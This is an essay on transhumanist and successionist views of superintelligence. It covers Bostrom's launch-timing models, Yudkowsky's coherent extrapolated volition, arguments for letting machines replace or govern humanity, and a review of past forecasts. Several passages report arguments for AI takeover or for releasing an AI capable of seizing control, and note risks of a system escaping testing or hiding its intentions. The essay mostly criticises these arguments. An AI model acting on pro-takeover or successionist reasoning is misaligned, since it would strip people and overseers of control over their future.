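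## The case for safe AI as the way to a posthuman future

Many people who want to control AI also have plans for it. They expect that once researchers solve alignment, a benevolent superintelligence will cure ageing, enhance anyone who asks and learn how to upload a mind. A transhumanist who agrees has good reason to put AI safety first, since the rest of the programme could follow from it.

Yudkowsky already held this view in 2001, when he listed an end to involuntary death among the aims of a Friendly AI. Bostrom presented the same view to philosophers in 2003.

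### What a friendly superintelligence might do

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology people can already foresee. His examples included an end to ageing and disease, mind uploading, precise control over one's moods, and the revival of cryonics patients. He thought a superintelligence could also help people increase their intellectual and emotional capacities, in which case nobody would need to enhance people before building it.

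All this depended on the machine's main goal, which he thought should be friendliness towards at least every human and probably many animals. He did not think it mattered much exactly how the superintelligence's benefits were divided, because even a tiny share might give a person a very long and very good life. He was more worried that its builders would make it serve only themselves, or would mistakenly create a world that looked good but had permanently lost something people need.

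Bostrom also argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. If its main goal were human welfare, it would keep that goal, because changing it would be bad for human welfare. He limited this argument to machines with a clearly defined main goal, which he recommended building. Today's AI companies train their models instead of writing the goals directly, so the argument offers little reassurance about a superintelligence built with present methods.

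In the same paper, Bostrom also argued for speed. He thought people would build superintelligence sooner or later and would then have to face its dangers. If it came before advanced nanotechnology, it could protect them from nanotechnology, whereas in the opposite order they would have to survive both. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

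Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance. Humanity then has a 72 per cent chance of surviving both (0.9 × 0.8), against 80 per cent if superintelligence comes first. But if a delay gives researchers time to halve the risk from superintelligence, the chance of surviving both rises to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), and the advantage of hurrying disappears. Bostrom did not say how much speed people should give up for care, but in "Astronomical Waste", published the same year, he gave safety overwhelming priority.

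Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) mostly argues for caution. It includes the principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. But Bostrom also noted that anyone who cares only about people now alive has more reason to hurry.

*Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes everything has gone well and asks what people would do with their time. Bostrom worries about more than unemployment. If a pill could make people fit, they would no longer need to exercise, and if a machine could raise children better than their parents, parenthood might seem like a hobby. He thinks much would survive, including pleasure, rich experience, games, and commitments to other people. People could also change their own minds so they never felt bored or useless, though some would regard that as losing the self they had hoped to preserve.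 How good such a life would be affects how much risk is worth taking to reach it.

### Asking what humanity would want

The makers of a benevolent AI have to give it some idea of what is good for people, and they may get this wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI, rather than its makers, should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together for longer.

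He explained the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would want in this sense. Applied to everyone, the procedure would go roughly like this:

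1. The AI models the minds of everyone alive, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates how their wishes would change if they had more knowledge, more time to think, fewer of the traits they dislike in themselves, and years of contact with other people who were changing too.
3. It keeps track of how far to trust each estimate. An estimate is less trustworthy if the person could have gone several ways, if their wishes contradict one another, or if the result would make no sense to them today.
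4. It looks for wishes that many of these imagined people share and few strongly oppose.
5. It acts on those wishes. If people would want a different procedure, or no such AI at all, it replaces itself or shuts down.

Yudkowsky wanted to start the extrapolation from the six billion people then living. The dead, the unborn and chimpanzees would have no direct say unless the extrapolated majority decided to include them.

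The plan does not commit humanity to becoming posthuman. Yudkowsky loathed ageing, but he did not make ending it part of the AI's goal. If better-informed people would choose to stay mortal, the AI should respect that. They might also choose something that would horrify people today, and he mentioned the possibility that everyone would be uploaded "whether they like it or not". He left so much open because he thought moral views improve. A programmer in 1800 might have built slavery into the AI, and today's programmers probably have blind spots too.

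This is less neutral than it looks, because Yudkowsky took "thought faster" to include thinking with more neurons. The AI would therefore be asking imaginary enhanced people whether real people should accept enhancement, and someone who believes that enhancement corrupts judgement has no reason to trust their answer. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested that the more alien an imagined self became, the less it could make the AI do, though it could still warn against things. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that is no reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it may be a reason not to destroy any. Two days later he decided that rules like this might not belong in the starting procedure.

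### When people's wishes conflict

Yudkowsky wanted to weigh wishes by how strong and settled they were, as well as by how many people held them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. He also expected people to agree more than they do now, because many disputes come from errors of fact or reasoning. He wrote that Israelis' and Palestinians' hatred for each other cancels out, whereas Gandhi's love for everyone adds to Martin Luther King's.

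This is rather hopeful, since most people are not much like Gandhi, and people can agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20 per cent of people care about fairness. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings on it and torture them, because the rule would not harm any of the voters. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", a person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project.

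If people's wishes did not converge, the AI was supposed to stop safely and report that humanity didn't want anything in particular. That would be better than guessing, but it would leave the programmers with a superintelligence and no agreed purpose for it. Yudkowsky thought they could try perhaps three definitions of what humanity wants. More attempts would give them too much influence over the result, because they could keep trying until they liked the answer.

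People's wishes might also converge on different things depending on where they start. Someone who studies philosophy for ten years and then raises children for ten may end up with different values from someone who does these in the opposite order. Yudkowsky didn't mind that there could be several stable end points, provided each was a nice place to live. But the procedure was supposed to discover what counts as nice. If its answer depends on the programmers' first choices, they have made part of the moral decision they were trying to avoid.

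The practical difficulties are just as serious. Yudkowsky thought it would be beyond hopeless to write such a procedure as an ordinary program, so the AI would already have to be intelligent enough to learn it. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might also be conscious, in which case the AI would be creating and discarding people to consult them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. In the essay itself, he made a narrower retraction, admitting that he had confused a procedure for choosing humanity's future with a description of that future. The general idea of having an AI work out its own goal from people's considered wishes survived, and Bostrom discussed it at length in *Superintelligence*. Researchers would still need a way to make a machine pursue that goal.

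### How long to wait

People who share this aim disagree sharply about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on superintelligence, although they seem to favour building it eventually. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues for moving much faster. Bostrom responds to their claim that if anyone builds it, everyone dies by saying that one could equally claim that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die soon, rather than to Russian roulette.

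His simplest calculation includes only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, they would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence now, instead of never, would then raise average life expectancy if

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

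which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years. The exact figure hardly matters, but the assumption that AI will defeat ageing does. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

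Judged by the average years of life people have left, an AI that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be an improvement, because the average would be 56 years. Hardly anyone would accept that. Bostrom adds later models in which extra years are worth less to someone who already has many, and the worst-off count for more. The first change calls for more caution, but he thinks the second usually favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait.

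Launching now or never are not the only choices, since people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. For people now alive, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the yearly chance of death that a successful AI would remove. More exactly, it follows from Bostrom's model that waiting pays while

yearly fall in P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

P is the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, m₀ is the yearly chance of death without superintelligence (1 in 40), and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The term 1 − P is included because the launch might have failed, so someone who dies while waiting loses only a chance of a long life.

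In a hypothetical case, the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. These numbers are not an estimate of the real risk.

| Years of delay | Risk at launch | People now alive who die before launch | Average years of life left, per person now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 1,120 |
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 1,148 |
| 3 | 10% | 7% | 1,169 |
| 5 | 7% | 12% | 1,159 |
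| 10 | 2% | 22% | 1,076 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 39% | 863 |

The best delay is 3.2 years, when the risk is just under 10 per cent. Another year of research would then reduce the risk by only about two percentage points, which is too little to make up for the deaths during that year. The average changes little over the first few years, so waiting slightly too long would barely lower it. Waiting ten years instead of three would reduce the average by 8 per cent and cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

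The best time to launch superintelligence depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses. If research removed only 2 per cent of the risk each year, people now alive would do best to launch immediately, because waiting would gain them little. If it removed 90 per cent, they should wait about 15 months. Valuing each future year 3 per cent less than the one before lengthens the best delay only from 3.2 to 3.7 years in one case.

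Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once an AI capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point and pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause might last from a few months to a few years. This plan works only if the developer can stop in time and the system neither escapes during testing nor hides its intentions. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work to less careful countries or into military programmes, or becoming a permanent ban.

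Progress against ageing without superintelligence would weaken the case for building superintelligence soon. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people were confident that treatments would soon reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. Ordinary longevity research could therefore help AI safety by reducing how much people would lose by waiting.

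### When future generations count

Bostrom's new argument is less of a departure from his earlier warnings than it seems, although Levy (2026) calls it "quite a leap" in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, an interview for *Wired*. Bostrom already wanted superintelligence as soon as possible in 2003, and his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately leaves out the future generations who were the main concern of "Astronomical Waste". When he posted the paper on a forum, he explained that he had originally planned to cover them too, and that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors. He does not say that society should accept a 97 per cent risk.

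Including future generations changes the result greatly. In the illustrative case above, suppose that humanity could last a billion years and faces no other danger while it waits. A year's delay then gives up only a billionth of the future, so people should keep waiting until another year of research would reduce the risk by less than about one in a billion. That takes 79 years, by which time 86 per cent of the people now alive would have died.

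But humanity does face other dangers. If they had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying it each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them, the best delay would fall to 17 years and the risk at launch would be about 0.4 per cent. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also warned that it would be rational for selfish developers to accept even higher risks. Better safety methods might then persuade them to launch while the danger was still far too high for everyone else.

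Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree about facts as well as values. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and research removes only 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people now alive should wait about 30 years before launching superintelligence, even if future generations count for nothing. By the same calculation, they should then launch it despite a 54 per cent chance of killing everyone, which Yudkowsky would certainly reject. To reach his conclusion, someone who accepts his view of the danger must therefore also care about something beyond the average lifespan of people now alive.

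The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström stands to gain from rushing AI development, but still objects to it. In *Full Speed Ahead*, he reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65.

### Who gets to decide

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, shares the plan's aim but objects to its politics. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) begin *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* by agreeing that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology could prevent it. But in *Superintelligence*, a review with the same title as Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) finds an elitist strain in both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He thinks their arguments lead to the conclusion that a small elite might do best to develop advanced AI in secret.

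Bell and Taillandier trace the phrase "AI vanguardism" to this review. In revolutionary politics, a vanguard is a small group that claims to act for everyone else because it understands their interests better than they do. Bell and Taillandier apply the charge to Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, which might be a superintelligence. A singleton would end dangerous competition between countries, but nobody could vote it out unless its designers had made that possible.

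Goertzel also thinks that Bostrom and Yudkowsky exaggerate the danger that is supposed to justify such a group. He argues that they show a superintelligence might be indifferent to people, then write as though this were likely. In his view, engineers will build and teach a mind themselves rather than pick one at random from all possible minds. That is a fair criticism of any argument that relies on random minds, though training can still go wrong in ways that teachers don't notice.

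Yudkowsky had answered the charge of elitism in 2004, writing that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would want them to consult everyone rather than write their own morality into it, and he concluded that he should do the same.

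This is a good reply to anyone who fears that the programmers would impose their own values. It answers Goertzel less well, because a small group would still choose the definition of humanity's wishes, appoint any Last Judge and decide when to switch the machine on. As Yudkowsky admitted, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Goertzel's objection would be much weaker if governments and the public could inspect the project and stop it, but they couldn't do that if the project were secret.

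The public has never agreed to the aim either. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Coherent extrapolated volition does not solve this problem, because it substitutes the wishes of people's imagined future selves for their actual consent. If a conscious adult refuses surgery, a doctor can't operate on the grounds that a wiser version of the patient would have agreed.

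Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same weakness. A heart patient decides whether to risk an operation, but building a superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk at once, whether or not they agreed. They would not all choose the same date for building it, since, as Bostrom points out, a dying person has much less to lose than a healthy young one. He could reply that nobody consented to ageing, and that a ban would also impose a decision on people who might have lived. That is true, so if consent has to be unanimous, either choice wrongs somebody. A public vote would at least let both groups be heard. Nobody could opt out of the risk of building a superintelligence, even if a benevolent one later let each person refuse enhancement or a longer life.

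## The case for machine successors, and the humanist reply

Some people want to enhance humans, some want to control AI, and others want to use safe AI to transform us. All of them hope that humans or their descendants will have a future. Successionists are willing to let AI replace humanity, and some think the universe would be better for it.

Samuel Butler described this prospect in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter he sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that we would eventually find ourselves "the inferior race". He expected machines to treat people much as people treat horses and dogs, and thought we might be better off tame than wild. Yet he ended by demanding "war to the death" against every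 machine, a passage Luke Muehlhauser quotes in his history of such ideas (lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Butler was at least partly joking, but successionists have since argued seriously for machine successors like those he described, and their opponents have argued seriously for resisting them.

### Mind children

Hans Moravec, who had also tried to calculate when computers would match the brain, gave successionism its best-known image, that of machines as humanity's children. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that people inherit much of what makes them human through culture rather than genes, and that machines could inherit it too. The machines would work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little had to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even how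 individual minds worked.

Moravec also had a more practical argument, which lukeprog quotes. He admitted that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but thought we had "very little choice" about building them if we wanted our culture to remain viable. Sooner or later, he argued, a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth or the sun will expand. A bigger and more capable culture can survive worse disasters, and the worst ones are rare, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of lasting forever.

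Moravec's mathematics is sound. If a culture faces a 10 per cent risk of destruction every century, it has a 35 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. If growth halves the risk each century, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent. But Moravec was calculating whether a culture would survive, not whether the people who started it would. He would count their replacement by machines as survival, while most people would see it as one of the disasters they wanted the machines to prevent.

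Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI who had supervised Eric Drexler's doctorate, asked "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" in *Scientific American* in 1994. He answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." Much of the article is about replacing worn-out parts of the body and brain, so some of these robots would be former humans. He cited research suggesting that people store about two bits a second in long-term memory. At that rate, a person storing memories for twelve hours a day would accumulate about three billion bits in a century, which would fit on a compact disc. Copying a person would take more than this, because a record of everything someone can recall would leave out how they think.

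Minsky added that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that we should not let their work go to waste. This is a strange obligation, because those creatures weren't working towards anything. Even if we do owe them something, it is unclear why machines would fulfill that obligation better than our grandchildren would.

Recent successionists rely less on family feeling. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon draws on the idea that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, and he sees the growth of intelligence as part of this process. An early statement of e/acc principles declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and contrasted this with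 transhumanism. Many people who use the label only want faster technological progress and less regulation.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, is more demanding. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and values. He doubts that an AI race would produce one, so he wants governments to coordinate and slow the race. A successionist can therefore support many of the same policies as someone who fears extinction.

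### Inevitable, permissible or good

Successionists often conflate three claims: that AI will replace us whatever we do, that letting it would be permissible, and that the result would be good.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, has argued for the first. He set out his reasons on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025:

1. No government or other organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
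2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession by digital minds, or by augmented humans, is inevitable. Steps 2 and 3 look much stronger than they did when Moravec wrote. Step 1 is weaker, because countries can agree to restrict a technology without a world government or a shared view of how to live. Step 4 isn't true among humans, since the cleverest people seldom rule, but it could be true of machines if the gap in ability were far larger. Even if all four steps hold, they imply only that other minds will become more powerful than ours, and humans might still survive.

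Inevitability would not make succession right either. Everyone dies eventually, but murder is still wrong. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) quotes Sutton as saying that "we should not resist succession", and Verdon as saying that we should follow the "will of the universe". If physics has already settled the outcome, our help is unnecessary, and if people can still choose, they need a reason beyond physics to choose succession. Sutton may mean only that fighting a change we can't prevent would make it more violent. That is reasonable advice about how to handle defeat, but it isn't a reason to want succession.

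Whether succession is permissible depends largely on how it happens. If people freely chose over many generations to have fewer children, and left machines to carry on, it is hard to say whom they would have wronged. But if machines took the land and energy that people need to live, they would be killing everyone, even if they later built a great civilisation. Moravec describes humans as parents who silently fade away, which makes the process sound much gentler than it might be.

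When asked about human extinction, Sutton said it would be OK if we were really "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". Someone could accept this conditional claim about what would be good and still deny that any engineer is permitted to act on it, just as most people would not let a surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five others.

### Heirs by design

The comparison with children is the most attractive part of the case. Parents don't expect their children to share all their values, and few would want the power to stop them from changing. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, extends this attitude to AI. He expects even unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts, so he would bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would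 with human children. His proposal that humans share the world with AIs is much easier to defend than the view that humans should leave it to them.

Today's AI models fit Moravec's picture better than any machine he could have built, because they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and so inherit our culture fairly literally. But a machine can understand people's values without acting on them.

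Human children are also born with human motives, which their parents don't have to design. They need love, feel shame, and usually become fond of the people who raise them. We can safely let them choose their own values partly because their motives are so close to ours to begin with. An AI's makers would have to train similar motives into it, and they don't yet know how to do so reliably.

Replacing humanity with machines would differ from ordinary inheritance, in which the parents die of something else and their other children are not disinherited. The losers would include every child alive at the time, along with parents who had never agreed to adopt a machine as their heir. The few thousand people who work on the most advanced AI systems may feel like parents to them, but that would not entitle them to give away what belongs to everyone else.

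### Whether anyone would be there

Successionists who want a world full of well-being also need their machine successors to be conscious. I. J. Good wrote in 1970 that if unconscious machines made people redundant and then extinct, the machines' society might continue in a complex and interesting way, but it would be pointless because "there would be no one there to be interested". He gave such a "zombie world" a utility of zero.

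This is a serious problem for anyone who wants only to increase intelligence in the universe. A civilisation without consciousness could prove theorems, cross the galaxy and use the energy of every star. It would meet Verdon's stated aim but be worth nothing to anyone. Faggella avoids the problem by requiring that successors be conscious, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness.

Good thought that many human societies had negative utility because most people in them lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. He considered a world of unconscious zombies preferable to such societies, so he did not conclude that humans must survive. By the same reasoning, machines that suffered would be worse than unconscious ones.

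Suppose that machine heirs have a 10 per cent chance of being conscious. If they are conscious and happy, their civilisation is worth 100 times the human future, because there are so many of them. If they are conscious and miserable, it is worth minus 100 times. The expected value of replacing humanity is then

0.1 × [100h − 100(1 − h)] = 20h − 10

where h is the chance that conscious machines would be happy, and the human future is worth 1. Replacement comes out ahead only if h is more than 55 per cent. At 60 per cent it is worth twice the human future, and at 40 per cent it is as bad as the first result is good. The numbers are invented, but nobody could estimate the real ones precisely enough to rely on the answer.

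There may also be no need to choose between humans and machines. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They compared giving these minds everything with giving them 99.99 per cent and leaving 0.01 per cent for humans. To a utilitarian, the second option is almost as good as the first, and it could be very good for humans, since a ten-thousandth of the accessible universe is a great deal. A utilitarian who could secure this arrangement would gain almost nothing from human extinction.

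### Utilitarians at the AI companies

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has advised Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2026 he argued that nobody could secure such an arrangement with any precision. He distinguishes accelerationists, who would let the fittest minds win, from utilitarians, who would fill the universe with happy minds. He thinks the utilitarians are more dangerous because their view sounds kind.

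Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10 per cent because AI will be morally superior. These are one person's impressions and could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Hendrycks adds that people with such views have reason to keep quiet. Michael Druggan left xAI after posting accelerationist opinions. His case suggests that some people hide their views, but it doesn't show how many.

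His main argument applies even if no one wants extinction. If the public voted to limit AI's power and keep humans in control, a utilitarian at an AI company might think the limits would permanently prevent an enormous amount of happiness, and that AIs with good values would govern better anyway. That person might then be tempted to release an AI capable of taking over, and accept some risk that it would kill everyone.

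Some utilitarians favour handing control to AI. Hendrycks quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who wants "philosophically reflective AIs" to take over because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. He also quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, who wrote that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

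The evidence about the companies themselves is thinner. Hendrycks notes that several senior people at Anthropic have worked with, lived with or married leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many utilitarian members. These ties show that people at Anthropic have heard utilitarian arguments, but not that they accept them. Anthropic also trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks fears, although that rule doesn't apply to its staff. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. His proposal that the US government block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies is therefore hard to justify. Strict controls on who can release a model would protect the public from reckless utilitarians, thieves and spies without anyone having to examine employees' moral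 philosophy.

Effective altruists replied in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on their movement's forum. One said that effective altruists are "almost obsessively" worried about extinction, and that a utilitarian might want humans to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. The same person complained that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong, even though slave owners would also have found its conclusions unwelcome. That is a fair point about his method, but slave owners objected to losing a privilege, whereas Hendrycks is objecting to everyone's death, which most people would reasonably count against a theory.

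Another participant argued that even a successionist needs to solve alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals and might not care about any creature's well-being, including its own. Someone replied that an AI could be very good at making itself happy and still kill everyone. They could both be right about different AIs, so a successionist who wants happy successors can't count on getting them by chance.

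Hendrycks would replace impartiality with Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. According to one reply, the paper that sets out the theory gives the family dog about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Eigenism may not protect humanity very well either. Many people now talk to a chatbot every day, and if connection determines what we owe others, some of them may owe the chatbot more than they owe a stranger on another continent.

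In November, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to lead instead. The two faults call for different remedies, because a person can have one without the other. An adviser with shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest whatever they think of machine minds, and a successionist may have no money at stake. Interest in AI welfare is also poor evidence that someone wants to hand power to AI. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers, urges members to work on AI welfare, but also on preventing a few humans from gaining too much power.

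### The "biological bootloader"

A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk applied the term to humanity on 3 August 2014, when he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he seemed to treat that role as an achievement, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

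*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood him to be describing a successor species. The metaphor supports these readings, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main system is running. But Musk didn't say in the post that humans should disappear, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that he still had concerns about AI safety.

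Musk gave a fuller answer in an interview released on 1 December, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated (*马斯克最新访谈*, 2026). He still expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but he wanted humans to remain as a last safeguard in case the machines proved less robust than they seemed. His ideal was the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's science fiction where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. He also repeated his account of a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a speciesist for insisting that humans must survive. Musk says this quarrel led him to start OpenAI.

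This fits much of what Musk said earlier, though his critics could call it a retreat after two months of bad publicity. *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) reports that in July he predicted humans would not be in charge of the world in ten years. In another interview, in October, translated by Huxiu, he said he expected superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Musk seems to think that we will lose control whatever we do, and to hope that we survive it. That future is tolerable to someone who mainly fears extinction, but it is still a defeat for someone who wants people to govern themselves.

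A similar argument broke out over the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in October that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres, a critic of both movements, counts this as support for human extinction. That goes well beyond what Alexander wrote, since he wants scientists to have enough time to solve alignment before anyone builds the machines. But another reader, shocked that so many AI safety people preferred a utopia run by AI to ordinary human progress, had noticed a real division.

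### What should last

These quarrels stem from a disagreement about what needs to survive into the future. Some people think it is the human species, some think it is human values, whoever holds them, and others think it is minds of any kind.

Yudkowsky is the clearest defender of the second view. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he argued that a future that did not inherit human morals in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile. He imagined a mind that shared nearly all our values but not our dislike of boredom. Such a mind might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He does not require the future's inhabitants to have human bodies. A successionist could object that chimpanzees would have said the same about their own values if they could, and that we are glad they could not prevent humans from evolving. But we judge that outcome by human values, and nothing guarantees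 that whatever comes next would be good by those values.

Transhumanists hold all three views in some form. In his definition, Huxley wanted "man remaining man". Bostrom would welcome descendants of high moral capacity, whether posthumans or machines, and Moravec was content to leave the world to his mind children. Max More's followers instead want to survive in person. A transhumanist who hopes to live for a thousand years gains nothing from a successor that isn't them, and has as much reason as anyone to fear being replaced.

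AI safety researchers are just as divided. Hendrycks puts human survival first. Yudkowsky would accept very strange descendants, as long as they still cared about the right things. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, asked in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018) which AIs would be "good successors" even if they didn't share our goals. He treated this as an open moral question that might matter if aligning AI proved too difficult.

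Their answers affect how long people should be willing to wait for safe AI. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a utilitarian needs extra assumptions to justify delay, for instance that AIs would lack morally valuable consciousness or that misaligned ones would cause immense suffering. Without such assumptions, a universe full of flourishing machines might make up for the loss of humanity.

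The extra assumption can be much weaker than that. Bostrom thought that removing a one per cent risk of extinction could justify ten million years of delay. If machine heirs would make the future 90 per cent as good as our descendants would, removing the same risk is worth a tenth as much, which still justifies a million years. At 99 per cent, it justifies 100,000 years. By this reasoning, only someone who expects the machines' future to be at least as good as ours has no reason to wait. Even that person might be wrong about the machines. People who wait can still build a successor later, but people who build a bad one probably couldn't regain control from it.

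## How the superintelligence forecasts have turned out

The question of how long to wait for safe AI matters only if someone might otherwise build a superintelligence. Researchers have been predicting one since the 1950s, long enough ago that we can now check much of what they said. They predicted how fast computers would improve, when machines would surpass people, whether machines would then improve themselves, and what would happen to humanity. A forecaster could easily be right about one of these and wrong about another.

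### The dates

No machine yet greatly exceeds people in nearly every domain, so every forecast of superintelligence by 2026 was wrong. Several of the best-known forecasts gave later dates. Bostrom's forecast in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) extends to 2033. Ray Kurzweil's best-known prediction, which Armstrong and Sotala (2012) quote in *How We're Predicting AI*, is for 2029.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
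|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | An intelligence explosion in 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century", people would build an ultraintelligent machine | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Hardware to match the brain in a supercomputer by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030 | Both came early, on his estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Not before 2005; otherwise open |
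| Bostrom, 1997 | A case for "superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the next century" | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | A target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a self-improving AI | Missed |
| Kurzweil | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | Passed in short tests; his own version is open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open |

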